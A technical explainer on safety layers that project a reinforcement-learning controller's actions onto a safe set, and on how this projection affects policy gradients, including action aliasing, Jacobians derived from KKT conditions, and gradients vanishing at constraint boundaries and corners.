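# How Safety Layers and Action Projection Affect Policy Gradients and Learning

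## What is a safety layer, and where does it sit in training?

A safety layer is a computation at the output of a learned controller. It checks each action the controller proposes against a set of constraints and replaces any action that breaks them with the closest one that does not. Engineers use safety layers when a controller that learns by trial and error has to run a drone, a robot arm or a cooling plant without damaging it. "Safety filter" is a broader term for any mechanism that checks proposed actions and changes the unsafe ones, whether or not it is part of the controller's network.

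Replacing the controller's action protects the machine but also interferes with learning. The controller learns from the results of its actions, but when the filter replaces an action, the results come from one the controller did not propose. Many proposals can be corrected to the same action, so some of the information that would normally guide learning is lost. How much is lost depends on the learning rule and on where the filter sits in training.

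### Returns, actors and critics

Reinforcement learning, the standard framework for learning control by trial and error, describes the task as a Markov decision process. At each time step the system is in a state $x$, the controller applies an action $u$, and the system moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on $x$ and $u$. Each step also yields a reward $r$. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each weighted by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less:

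$$g_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}.$$

The controller itself is the policy $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. Training looks for the $\theta$ that gives the highest expected return $J(\theta)$. (Control engineers often minimize a cost instead, which only flips the sign.)

Most methods for continuous actions train two networks, an actor and a critic. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates either $v(x)$, the return expected from state $x$, or $q(x,u)$, the return expected after taking action $u$ in state $x$ and then following the policy. Training moves $q$ at each visited state and action towards the observed reward plus $\gamma$ times the critic's estimate for the next step. The advantage of $u$ is $q(x,u) - v(x)$, which measures how much better that action is than the policy's average behaviour in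 the same state.

The actor then moves its parameters a little way along the gradient of $J$. A deterministic policy outputs a single action for each state, $u = \pi_\theta(x)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\, \nabla_u q(x,u)\right], \quad u = \pi_\theta(x).$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the states that the policy visits, $\nabla_u q$ is the direction in which the action should move to raise the predicted return, and $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta$ translates that direction into a change of the parameters. A stochastic policy draws its action at random from a probability density $\pi_\theta(u \mid x)$, and its gradient is

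$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Psi(x,u)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)\right].$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u \mid x)$ is the score function, the direction of parameter change that makes the sampled action $u$ more probable. The weight $\Psi$ is commonly $q$ or the advantage. Actions that turned out better than average become more likely, and the others become less likely. Both formulas appear in this form in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic comparison of ways to combine a projection with training. The deterministic gradient depends on the slope of the critic at one action, while the stochastic gradient depends on differences in return among the sampled actions. A filter can damage either gradient, but in different ways.

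### Harmless now, or safe from now on

Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second towards a wall 60 metres away, and its brakes can slow it by at most 8 metres per second every second. It needs about 56 metres to stop. If the controller lets the car coast for one second, the car hits nothing during that second, but it is then only 30 metres from the wall and still needs 56 metres to stop, so a crash is unavoidable.

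A constraint that covers only the present moment is therefore not enough to keep the system safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set* (Gros, Zanon and Bemporad, 2020) uses separate inequalities for present and future safety. The first, $h(x,u) \le 0$, means that the system is safe now. The second, $s(x,u) \le 0$, means that safety can still be guaranteed at every later time after taking action $u$ in state $x$. The functions $h$ and $s$ usually differ. The actions that satisfy the second inequality in state $x$ form the safe action set.

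Control theory makes the idea precise through invariance. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller et al., 2026) calls a set of states control invariant if, from every state in it, some permitted action keeps the system inside. If no state in the set violates a constraint, a controller that keeps the system inside it is always safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2025) takes the largest such set and defines the safe actions as all those certain to keep the system in it. This definition admits every action with a safe continuation, but the largest set is hard to compute for complicated systems. Filters used in practice mostly rely on a smaller set inside it, often a convex one, so they also change some safe actions. A filter that rarely changes safe actions is called permissive.

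### The projection

Given a safe action set, the filter still needs a rule for choosing the replacement. Projection picks the nearest member. Write $u$ for the proposed action and $\bar u$ for the executed action, the one that reaches the machine. Then

$$\bar u = \Phi(x,u) = \arg\min_{v} \tfrac{1}{2}\|v - u\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s(x,v) \le 0.$$

The safety layer leaves a safe proposal unchanged, since the nearest safe action is the proposal itself. It moves an unsafe proposal to the boundary of the safe set, where at least one constraint holds with equality. Such a constraint is called active. The difference $\bar u - u$ is called the correction. Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe action set is convex so that the nearest point is unique and $\Phi$ is an ordinary function.

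A safety layer does not have to choose the nearest safe action to keep the system safe. Oh and colleagues require only that their perfect filter always output a safe action and leave safe proposals unchanged. Any other safe replacement would protect the system equally well. The nearest safe action is a reasonable stand-in for the action the policy proposed, but choosing it makes no use of the reward, so it may not be the best safe action.

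### Where the constraints come from

The easiest source to obtain is a model learned from logged data. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), which gave the safety layer its name, starts from a safety signal $c(x)$, a measurable quantity, such as a temperature, that must stay below a limit $c_{\max}$. It approximates the signal's value one step later as $c(x) + b(x)^\top u$, where a neural network computes the vector $b(x)$ from the state. Dalal and colleagues fit the network to recorded transitions by least squares, and 1,000 episodes of random actions per task were enough in their experiments. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the projection minimizes a squared distance under linear constraints, which is a quadratic program. If at most one constraint is active, the solution takes three lines of code. In their simulated tasks,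 the layer prevented every violation during training. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) object in *Safety Filtering While Training* that such a layer tries to prevent a violation only at the next step and guarantees nothing beyond it. Dalal and colleagues restrict their claim to systems whose actions have fairly short-term effects, and they leave a small margin before the true limit to allow for inertia, though the coasting car would need a much larger one.

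A control barrier function builds the future into the constraint. It applies most neatly to control-affine systems, $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, in which the action enters the rate of change of the state linearly. The designer picks a differentiable function $h$ of the state (from here on $h$ means this function) that is non-negative exactly on the set to be kept. In the definition of Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, $h$ is a control barrier function if in every state some admissible action satisfies

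$$\nabla h(x)^\top f(x) + \nabla h(x)^\top g(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The left side is the rate at which $h$ changes. Far inside the set $h$ may fall quickly; as the state nears the boundary the permitted rate of fall shrinks, and at the boundary it is zero. Any sufficiently smooth controller that obeys the inequality keeps the system in the set, provided that the gradient of $h$ does not vanish on the boundary. The state is known when the controller acts, so $f$, $g$ and $\nabla h$ are just numbers at that moment and the inequality is linear in $u$ (strictly, affine, since it has a constant term). Finding the closest action that satisfies it is again a quadratic program, and the result is the CBF-QP filter.

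The condition is harder to use when the constraint concerns position and the action is a force. The force changes the velocity at once but the position only later, so $\nabla h^\top g$ is zero and the action drops out of the inequality. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, construct a modified barrier function for such cases, but they leave open how to do so when the actuators have limits. In discrete time the condition applies to $h$ at the next state, and Schoellig and colleagues point out that it can then be nonlinear in $u$, which may leave a small non-convex problem to solve.

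A predictive safety filter checks actions by planning ahead, so it doesn't need an explicit description of the safe action set. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018), the filter plans a sequence of $N$ actions at each step. The predicted states must satisfy all constraints and end in a small terminal set, where a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter chooses the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed action, and applies only that first action. If no new plan exists at a later step, it follows the rest of the last valid plan and then switches to the backup controller. When the model is uncertain, tightening the plan's constraints keeps the system safe with a chosen probability. The filter doesn't need a large invariant set computed in advance, but it must solve an optimization problem over the whole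 horizon at every step. The problem is a quadratic program when the dynamics and constraints are linear, and a harder non-convex problem when the dynamics are nonlinear.

For one constraint at one moment, the learned linear model and the barrier condition come down to the same geometry. Each can be written as $n^\top u \le d$, a half-space of allowed actions with a flat boundary, where $n$ is the vector perpendicular to that boundary. If the proposal violates the inequality, the executed action is

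$$\bar u = u - \frac{n^\top u - d}{n^\top n}\, n.$$

With ordinary distance, the correction runs entirely along $n$, the normal direction, and leaves the part of the proposal tangential to the boundary unchanged. But the designer can choose a different measure of which action is "closest". *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) uses a weighted distance, and with unequal weights the correction can tilt away from $n$.

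### Three places for the filter

The simplest arrangement adds the filter only at deployment, to a finished controller, which need not be a learned one. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, mounted a filter based on control barrier functions on a modified F-16 and tested it with a human pilot in fourteen scenarios over five flights. The filter, which blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre instead of solving a quadratic program, kept the aircraft within its limits on altitude, acceleration and position even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. When the controller is a learned policy, adding the filter this late leaves the training gradients unchanged, because they are computed without it. However, the policy has not been trained on the filtered system, and it may repeatedly push against a constraint while the filter corrects it,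 causing an oscillation that engineers call chattering. In experiments by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues with a small quadrotor, a policy trained without the filter followed its reference path badly once the filter was switched on. A policy trained with the filter and a penalty on corrections flew more smoothly and accurately.

In filter-in-environment training, which Markgraf and colleagues call safe environment RL (SE-RL), the filter runs from the start, but the learning algorithm treats it as part of the unknown environment. The policy outputs $u$, the filter turns it into $\bar u$ without the algorithm observing the change, and the algorithm receives a reward and a new state. Oh and colleagues define the resulting filtered decision process by giving $u$ the transition probabilities and rewards that the original system has for $\Phi(x,u)$. Any standard algorithm can run on this process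 unmodified, and both gradient formulas keep their form, with a critic that takes the proposed action as its input. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses this approach for robots that compete against an opponent. It keeps the same filter in training and deployment so that the policy can learn task strategies that avoid unnecessary overrides.

Algorithms that learn only from the current policy's behaviour have to store the proposed action in their training data, together with the reward and next state that the executed action produced, because the policy sampled the proposed action. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues note that algorithms that can also learn from other controllers' data may store the executed action instead, as though an expert had supplied it.

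Filter-in-policy training (safe policy RL, or SP-RL) treats the filter as part of the policy rather than part of the environment. The projection becomes the last layer of the policy network, a safety layer in the strict sense, and the environment receives only safe actions. The critic takes the executed action as its input. For a deterministic policy, the gradient must pass backwards through the projection. This adds the projection Jacobian to the chain rule, a matrix that describes how the executed action changes when the proposed action changes slightly. The algorithm therefore has explicit information about the filter, whereas filter-in-environment training must learn the filter's effects from data. However, the projection must be differentiable, and every update takes more computation.

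### A step with two actions

A small example makes the difference concrete. A robot moves on a floor, and its action $u = (u_1, u_2)$ is its velocity to the right and its velocity forward. A wall stands one metre to its right. Take $h$ to be the distance to the wall and $\alpha(h) = h$. Moving right at speed $u_1$ shrinks $h$ at the rate $u_1$, so the barrier condition reads $-u_1 \ge -1$, or

$$u_1 \le 1.$$

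The policy proposes $(3, 0)$. With $n = (1,0)$ and $d = 1$, the correction is $(-2, 0)$, so the robot executes $(1, 0)$. The constraint is active, with $u_1$ as the normal direction and $u_2$ as the tangential one. The robot would have executed the same action and earned the same reward if the policy had proposed $(2, 0)$ or $(30, 0)$. This is an example of action aliasing. If the policy had proposed $(3, 0.5)$, the robot would have executed $(1, 0.5)$, and the result could have been different.

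If the filter is added only at deployment, training is over and the policy learns nothing from this step. In filter-in-environment training, the algorithm can credit this reward to $(3, 0)$, although the robot executed $(1, 0)$. In filter-in-policy training, the critic attributes the reward to $(1, 0)$, and the update has to account for how changing $(3, 0)$ would have changed the executed action. Suppose the task would have gone better with a gentler $(0.5, 0)$. Can the policy learn from this step that its first component should decrease, and by how much, or can it learn only about the second?

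## How is a projection differentiated?

In filter-in-policy training, whether the robot's policy can learn from that step to move right more slowly depends on the projection Jacobian. For one flat boundary, the Jacobian can be derived in a few lines of algebra. With several constraints or a curved boundary, the derivative of the executed action still has a simple formula, even though the action itself often does not.

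### One flat boundary

With a number $\lambda$ that is zero for safe proposals, the earlier formula for the half-space $n^\top u \le d$ covers every case:

$$\bar u = u - \lambda n, \qquad \lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{n^\top u - d}{n^\top n}\right).$$

Here $n$ and $d$ depend on the state but not on the proposal, so only $u$ varies when we differentiate. Write $M$ for the projection Jacobian and $I$ for the identity matrix. Then

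$$M = \frac{\partial \bar u}{\partial u} = I - \frac{n n^\top}{n^\top n} \ \text{ if } n^\top u > d, \qquad M = I \ \text{ if } n^\top u < d.$$

Outside the safe set, multiplying a vector by $M$ removes its normal component and keeps the tangential one. The robot's wall has $n = (1, 0)$, which gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The first column is zero because of action aliasing: a small change in the proposed speed to the right leaves the executed action unchanged.

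In the deterministic policy gradient, the chain rule puts $M$ between the policy and the critic:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(x)\, M\, \nabla_{\bar u}\, q(x, \bar u)\right].$$

Suppose the critic's gradient at $(1, 0)$ is $(-1, 0.2)$, so the return would rise if the robot moved more slowly to the right and slightly faster forward. Multiplying by $M$ leaves $(0, 0.2)$. The policy can learn only about its second component from this step, although most of the possible improvement was in the first.

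A better critic would not prevent this gradient loss, which occurs when the critic's gradient is multiplied by the projection Jacobian. The same loss occurs in training without a critic. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) differentiates the reward through a differentiable simulator. The executed action affects the reward both immediately and through the next state, and the projection Jacobian multiplies the sum of the two effects.

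### The original safety layer

The layer of Dalal and colleagues is this formula with learned coefficients. For safety signal $i$, the learned vector $b_i(x)$ plays the part of $n$, and the remaining room $c_{i,\max} - c_i(x)$ plays the part of $d$. For each signal the layer computes

$$\lambda_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{b_i(x)^\top u + c_i(x) - c_{i,\max}}{b_i(x)^\top b_i(x)}\right),$$

picks the signal with the largest $\lambda_i$, and subtracts $\lambda_i b_i(x)$ from the proposal. The formula assumes that at most one constraint is active at the executed action.

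Picking the largest $\lambda_i$ is only reliable when the signals have similar scales. Suppose a one-dimensional action $u$ has the limits $u \le 1$ and $10u \le 5$, and the policy proposes $u = 3$. The two values of $\lambda_i$ are 2 and 0.25, so the rule enforces the first limit and returns 1, which violates the second. The correct answer is 0.5, where only the second constraint is active, so the formula's requirement of a single active constraint is met. Comparing the lengths of the corrections, $\lambda_i \|b_i\|$, gives 2 and 2.5 and selects the second constraint. In the experiments of Dalal and colleagues, every signal was a distance to a boundary, so the scales were probably similar enough that both rules would work.

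For each signal, a network with a single hidden layer of 10 neurons was enough to produce $b_i(x)$. Its prediction error did not reliably indicate how well the layer performed. When Dalal and colleagues collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the regression was more accurate than with a new random action at every step, but the layer performed worse. They concluded that the data must above all be exploratory. An error in the direction of $b_i$ both misplaces the executed action and makes $M$ remove the wrong direction from the gradient.

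A general neural network that took both state and action as inputs could also correct unsafe actions, but the corrections had no closed-form solution, so each one needed its own run of gradient descent. This was slow and sensitive to the step size, and it could stop at a local minimum.

In two of the four test tasks, a ball on a line or in a cube had to follow a target that jumped every two seconds, and the policy set the ball's velocity. In the other two, a spaceship in a corridor or a diamond-shaped arena had to reach a fixed target, and the policy set its thrust. An episode ended if the ball left its region or the ship's bow touched a wall. The learning algorithm was DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), a standard actor-critic method for deterministic policies. Dalal and colleagues compared DDPG with the layer, without it, and with a penalty for coming near a boundary, for which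 they chose the best of six margins in each task.

With the layer, there were no violations in any task across all 10 random seeds, but only crossings of the outer boundary counted as violations. In the ball tasks, the layer tried to keep the ball between 0.1 and 0.9, while the episode ended only when the ball left the range from 0 to 1. The layer also gave the highest returns in the ball tasks, and only DDPG with the layer learned the spaceship tasks. Much of this advantage arose because violations ended episodes. The spaceship earned its reward only at the target, and without the layer it kept hitting a wall, which ended the episode before it got there.

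The results therefore show that the layer helped exploration, but they show little about gradients. It is unclear whether gradients passed through the layer at all. Dalal and colleagues call it differentiable almost everywhere, but they do not write out the actor's update or say that they backpropagated through the correction. They also describe the layer as a simple calculation that any continuous controller can use, learned or not. However, the later paper *Escaping from Zero Gradient* (Lin, Hung and colleagues, 2021) cites the work as an example of end-to-end policy gradients through a differentiable projection layer, and Markgraf and colleagues also list it among methods that keep the gradient flowing through the safeguard. The learning curves cannot settle the matter, since an actor trained with or without $M$ could have produced them, so the study is weak evidence for or against training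 through a projection.

### Differentiating the optimality conditions

For a general safe set, one can differentiate the equations that the executed action satisfies instead of a formula for the action itself. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. They give each constraint $s_i(x, v) \le 0$ a multiplier $\mu_i$, which measures how strongly that constraint holds the action back. At the executed action,

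$$\bar u - u + \sum_i \mu_i \nabla s_i(x, \bar u) = 0, \qquad s_i(x, \bar u) \le 0, \qquad \mu_i \ge 0, \qquad \mu_i\, s_i(x, \bar u) = 0.$$

The first condition makes the correction a combination of the constraints' normal vectors. The last condition means that only active constraints can contribute to the correction. With one flat constraint, $\mu$ is the same as $\lambda$ in the earlier formula.

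The implicit function theorem turns such equations into derivatives. If a small change of the unknowns always disturbs the equations, then near the solution the unknowns are a differentiable function of the data, and a linear system gives the derivative. Gros and colleagues apply the theorem as follows. Keep only the constraints with positive multipliers and make their gradients the columns of a matrix $A$. Now move the proposal by a tiny amount $du$. The same constraints stay active, so the changes in the executed action and the multipliers satisfy

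$$H\, d\bar u + A\, d\mu = du, \qquad A^\top d\bar u = 0, \qquad \text{with } H = I + \sum_i \mu_i \nabla^2 s_i(x, \bar u).$$

The identity in $H$ comes from the squared distance, and the second term from the curvature of the constraints. The equation $A^\top d\bar u = 0$ allows the executed action to move only along the boundary. Let the columns of $N$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span these tangential directions, so that $A^\top N = 0$ and $d\bar u = Nz$ for some vector $z$. Multiplying the first equation by $N^\top$ eliminates $d\mu$ and leaves $N^\top H N z = N^\top du$. Solving for $z$ gives the result:

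$$d\bar u = M\, du, \qquad M = N\,(N^\top H N)^{-1} N^\top.$$

From right to left, $N^\top$ keeps the tangential part of the change, the inverse rescales it for curvature, and $N$ turns it back into an action. When the constraints are flat, $H = I$ and $M = N N^\top$. For a single constraint, this equals $I - nn^\top/(n^\top n)$. Each further independent constraint that becomes active removes one more direction. If the robot also has a forward speed limit $u_2 \le 0.4$, the proposal $(3, 0.5)$ is projected to the corner $(1, 0.4)$, where no tangential direction is left and $M = 0$.

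Gros and colleagues show that an algorithm that executes projected actions but leaves $M$ out of the actor's update generally gets a biased gradient. In the robot example, the biased update would use the full vector $(-1, 0.2)$. This update does not follow the gradient of the return, but it would lower $u_1$, which the exact gradient cannot do.

The derivation needs two regularity conditions. The linear independence constraint qualification (LICQ) requires the gradients of the active constraints to be linearly independent, so that no active constraint is redundant. LICQ fails if a designer enters the same wall twice. Any split of the multiplier between the two copies is then valid, so the linear system has no unique solution, even though the executed action is still well defined. The second-order sufficient condition requires $N^\top H N$ to be positive definite. This means that any small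 step along the boundary moves the executed action farther from the proposal. Convex constraint functions always satisfy this condition because their curvature only adds to $H$.

A weighted distance changes the Jacobian but does not restore the normal signal. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, give a closed-form solution of the CBF-QP filter for any number of constraints and any positive definite weight matrix $R$. Differentiating their formula with respect to the proposal, with the active normals as the columns of $B$, gives

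$$M_R = I - R^{-1}B\,(B^\top R^{-1} B)^{-1} B^\top.$$

With the robot's wall and $R = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, the proposal $(3, 0)$ now leads to $(1, 1)$, and raising $u_1$ by 0.1 raises the executed forward speed by 0.05. The projection's Jacobian is not symmetric, so the policy gradient must use its transpose. If the critic's gradient at the executed action is again $(-1, 0.2)$, the policy receives $(0.1, 0.2)$. The critic's $-1$ still contributes nothing, and the first component now has the wrong sign. It pushes $u_1$ up because the filter converts excess speed to the right into forward speed.

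### A curved boundary

Let the safe action set be the unit disc, described by $s(v) = \tfrac12(\|v\|^2 - 1) \le 0$, and let the policy propose $(2, 0)$. The nearest safe action is $(1, 0)$. The gradient of $s$ there is $(1, 0)$, so the first KKT condition reads $(1,0) - (2,0) + \mu(1,0) = 0$ and gives $\mu = 1$. The second derivative of $s$ is $I$, hence $H = 2I$. The tangential direction is $N = (0, 1)^\top$, and

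$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The normal response is zero, as it was at the wall, but the tangential response is only half as large. For example, the proposal $(2, 0.1)$ projects to about $(0.999, 0.05)$, on the same ray from the centre. The tangential response is $1/r$ for a proposal at distance $r$ from the centre, whereas at a flat wall it does not depend on distance. A proposal ten units from the centre therefore passes on only a tenth of the tangential signal.

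The response grows rather than shrinks when the boundary curves the other way. Suppose the disc is unsafe and the policy proposes an action inside it, at distance $r < 1$ from the centre. The tangential response is again $1/r$, which is now greater than 1. At the centre, every point on the edge is equally near, so the second-order condition fails and the projection has no derivative.

Curved sets arise in practice when a quadratic barrier function is applied in discrete time. In *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer*, Findeisen, Hirt and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated drone to fly through narrow mazes by imitating a planning controller. At each time step, the accelerations allowed by their barrier condition formed an ellipse. They wrote ten iterations of a projection method as ten blocks of the network and backpropagated through them,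 a technique called unrolling, instead of differentiating the KKT conditions. Every iteration starts and ends inside the ellipse, so the result is safe even though stopping after ten makes it somewhat less accurate.

Findeisen and colleagues note that even with unrolling, the gradient can vanish where the filtered output barely responds to the proposal, so they added a small loss term that compares the proposal directly with the expert's action. Training through the layer had mixed results. With 10,000 training examples, 102 of 108 test flights reached the goal, compared with 60 when the layer was added only after training. Adding the layer after training did better with 20,000 examples (102 flights against 90) and with the full set of about 83,000 (102 against 96). No flight with an active layer touched a wall.

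### What the software automates

*Learning to Optimize by Differentiable Programming* (2026) describes unrolling and implicit differentiation as complementary. Unrolling differentiates through the steps the solver took, while implicit differentiation differentiates the conditions that hold at the solution. Two widely used tools apply implicit differentiation, so their users don't need to derive $M$ by hand.

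*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) introduced a network layer whose output is the solution of a quadratic program. The program's matrices and vectors can all depend on earlier layers. To make a safety layer, the user sets the quadratic term to the identity and the linear term to $-u$, and supplies the constraints $n^\top v \le d$. The forward pass solves the program, and the backward pass takes the critic's gradient and solves one linear system built from the differentiated KKT conditions. For a projection with strictly active constraints, this gives $M$ times the critic's gradient without forming $M$. The backward pass adds little computation because it reuses matrix factors from the forward pass. It also gives derivatives with respect to $n$ and $d$, which are needed when the constraints themselves are learned. OptNet's constraints are linear, so it can represent the robot's wall but not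 the disc.

*Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) introduces cvxpylayers, software that covers a much wider class of convex problems, including the disc. The user writes the objective and constraints almost as they appear on paper. The software translates them into a cone program, a standard form with a linear objective and a convex cone as its constraint, then solves it and differentiates the optimality conditions. Earlier software for cone programs left the translation to the user. For the chain rule to work efficiently, the cone program's data must depend affinely on the problem's parameters. The paper defines a grammar, disciplined parametrized programming, that guarantees this. An ordinary projection with state-dependent $n$, $d$ and $u$ fits the grammar. A state-dependent weight matrix $R$ does not fit directly, so the user has to supply its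 square root and introduce the correction $v - u$ as a separate variable.

This generality is useful because a safe action set can seldom be written as a short list of inequalities in the action. Markgraf and colleagues call an action safe if every state the system might reach at the next step, given bounded disturbances, lies in an invariant set. They represent the set of reachable states and the invariant set as zonotopes, which are polytopes defined by a centre and a list of generator vectors. Checking that one zonotope contains the other adds an auxiliary matrix and vector to the optimization, along with equality constraints that tie them to the action. The derivative of the executed action then comes from a KKT system with many more unknowns than the action has components. They use cvxpylayers for this calculation, which adds some computing time.

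### Kinks

The formula for $M$ assumes that every active constraint has a positive multiplier. A constraint can also be only just active, with the executed action on its boundary but a multiplier of zero, so the constraint does not change the action. For the robot, this happens when the policy proposes exactly $u_1 = 1$. The first component of the executed action is $\min(u_1, 1)$, whose slope is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, so it has a kink at the limit and no derivative there. Lin and colleagues point out that projecting a single number onto the non-negative numbers is the same as applying the ReLU, $\max(0, u)$, a common building block of neural networks that has the same kind of kink.

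Kinks also occur far from the safe set. With the forward speed limit $u_2 \le 0.4$, the proposal $(3, 0.4)$ lies on the border between proposals that project to the wall and those that project to the corner. The executed forward speed equals the proposed speed below that border and stays at 0.4 above it.

The Clarke generalized Jacobian extends the derivative to such points. It is a set of matrices: all limits of ordinary Jacobians at nearby points where these exist, together with all weighted averages of the limits. At the proposal $(1, 0)$ the limit from inside the safe set is $I$, the limit from outside is the wall's $M$, and the generalized Jacobian is

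$$\left\{ \begin{pmatrix} t & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} : 0 \le t \le 1 \right\}.$$

The definition needs a locally Lipschitz function, meaning one whose output, near any given point, changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input. Projection onto a fixed convex set qualifies because it never moves two points farther apart. For quadratic programs with a positive definite objective and no redundant equality constraints, Amos and Kolter prove that the generalized Jacobian exists everywhere and contains a single matrix except on a set of measure zero. Mestres and colleagues prove a similar result for the CBF-QP filter as a function of the state. Each combination of active constraints has its own region of states. The executed action is a smooth function of the state inside each region and, under LICQ, remains locally Lipschitz across the borders.

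Software still has to return a value at a kink, where the linear system for the derivative may have no unique solution. In that case, cvxpylayers computes a least-squares solution, which Agrawal and colleagues call a heuristic quantity. Gros and colleagues disregard states where a constraint is only just active because these states have measure zero. This is reasonable when a policy's proposals have no special relation to the constraints, but a policy that has learned to act exactly at a limit can propose a boundary action in many of the states it visits. A tiny change in its parameters then determines whether the next update uses $I$ or a matrix that removes the normal direction.

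## When does the gradient vanish at the constraint boundary?

When the filter corrects an action proposed by a deterministic policy, the amount of gradient the policy loses depends on the shape of the safe action set around the executed action, and at a corner the gradient can vanish entirely.

### Which proposals share an executed action

Take a convex safe action set and a point $b$ on its boundary. The normal cone at $b$ contains every direction that points at least 90 degrees away from all steps from $b$ to other safe actions:

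$$N(b) = \{\, n : n^\top (v - b) \le 0 \ \text{ for every safe action } v \,\}.$$

Suppose the policy proposes $u = b + n$ with $n$ in this cone. For any safe action $v$,

$$\|v - u\|^2 = \|v - b\|^2 + \|n\|^2 - 2\,n^\top(v - b) \ \ge\ \|n\|^2 = \|b - u\|^2,$$

so no safe action is closer to the proposal than $b$, and the filter executes $b$. Any positive multiple of $n$ also lies in the cone, so every proposal on the outward ray from $b$ along $n$ leads to the same executed action. Markgraf and colleagues define action aliasing in this way.

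At the robot's wall, the cone at $(1, 0)$ is a single ray pointing right. At the corner $(1, 0.4)$ created by the forward speed limit, the cone is a quadrant containing every proposal with $u_1 \ge 1$ and $u_2 \ge 0.4$. In general, the cone's dimension equals the number of independent active constraints. When this number equals the number of action components, $M$ is zero and the whole gradient vanishes. If the action has only one component, a single active limit makes the gradient vanish.

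Corners matter more when proposals are far from the safe set. For example, if the safe set is the square with corners $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$ and proposals are spread evenly around a circle of radius 2 with the same centre, a third of them project to a corner. At radius 10, 87% do. This fits Lin and colleagues' remark that the problem can be particularly severe early in training, when an untrained network is likely to propose actions far outside the safe set.

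### A stuck proposal

Return to the robot with only the wall, $u_1 \le 1$, and suppose the critic has learned the value of each executed action exactly:

$$q(\bar u) = -\|\bar u - (0.5,\ 2)\|^2.$$

The robot does the task best when it moves right at 0.5 and forward at 2. The policy's only parameters are the two components of its proposed action, which starts at $(3, 0)$. The robot executes $(1, 0)$, where the critic's gradient is $(-1, 4)$. Multiplying this gradient by $M$ gives $(0, 4)$.

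With a step size of 0.1, the proposal moves to $(3, 0.4)$, then to $(3, 0.72)$. Each further update closes a fifth of the remaining gap in forward speed, so the proposal converges to $(3, 2)$. The robot then executes $(1, 2)$, which has a value of $-0.25$, while the best safe action, $(0.5, 2)$, has a value of 0. The critic's gradient at $(1, 2)$ is $(-1, 0)$, which correctly points towards a slower approach to the wall. But this gradient is normal to the boundary, so $M$ removes all of it, and the policy never reaches the best safe action.

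If the optimum is instead at $(2, 2)$, on the unsafe side of the limit, the proposal again converges to $(3, 2)$ and the robot again executes $(1, 2)$. The value is now $-1$, the best that any safe action can achieve, so the stuck proposal that failed in the first task is optimal in this one. The critic's gradient at the executed action distinguishes the two cases, since it is $(-1, 0)$ in the first and $(2, 0)$ in the second, but multiplying it by $M$ gives zero in both.

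Markgraf and colleagues made policies get stuck in both ways with learned critics. They fixed one state of a simulated quadrotor, trained a critic on random actions, and then applied 50 gradient steps to a policy whose only parameters were the action's components. The best action was safe, but the policy made no progress towards it in the normal direction. In a navigation task where the best action was unsafe and the best safe one lay on the boundary, the policy got stuck at a corner of the safe set. With $M = 0$ at a corner, the policy stays there even if a nearby point on an edge would be better.

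### Why a zero gradient is not an error

In the first task, the value of the filtered action for any proposal with $u_1 > 1$ is

$$q(\Phi(x,u)) = -0.25 - (u_2 - 2)^2.$$

The formula does not contain $u_1$, so its slope in that direction is zero. The policy is on a plateau, where the gradient is exact but gives no direction for improvement. A biased gradient, by contrast, differs on average from the true slope.

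The distinction matters because the usual remedies for a poor gradient estimate do not help on a plateau. More data does not help because the true gradient there is zero. Adding exploration noise to the actions, as DDPG does, does not help either. The critic may learn from the noisy actions that slower ones earn more, but the actor's update still computes $M$ at the noise-free proposal. Filter-in-environment training does not use $M$, but its critic takes the proposed action as input, so an accurate critic has the same flat region. To improve the return at this state, $u_1$ has to fall from 3 to below 1, and the return does not change until it does.

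### Leaving out the Jacobian

An algorithm can also apply the critic's gradient at the executed action directly to the proposal, without $M$. Gros and colleagues advise against this because the resulting update is biased, but it does better in the robot's first task. It moves the proposal from $(3, 0)$ along $(-1, 4)$, so with a step size of 0.1 the first component falls by 0.1 per update and reaches the limit after 20 updates. Inside the safe set, $M$ is the identity, so the update is no longer biased and the proposal converges to the best action, $(0.5, 2)$.

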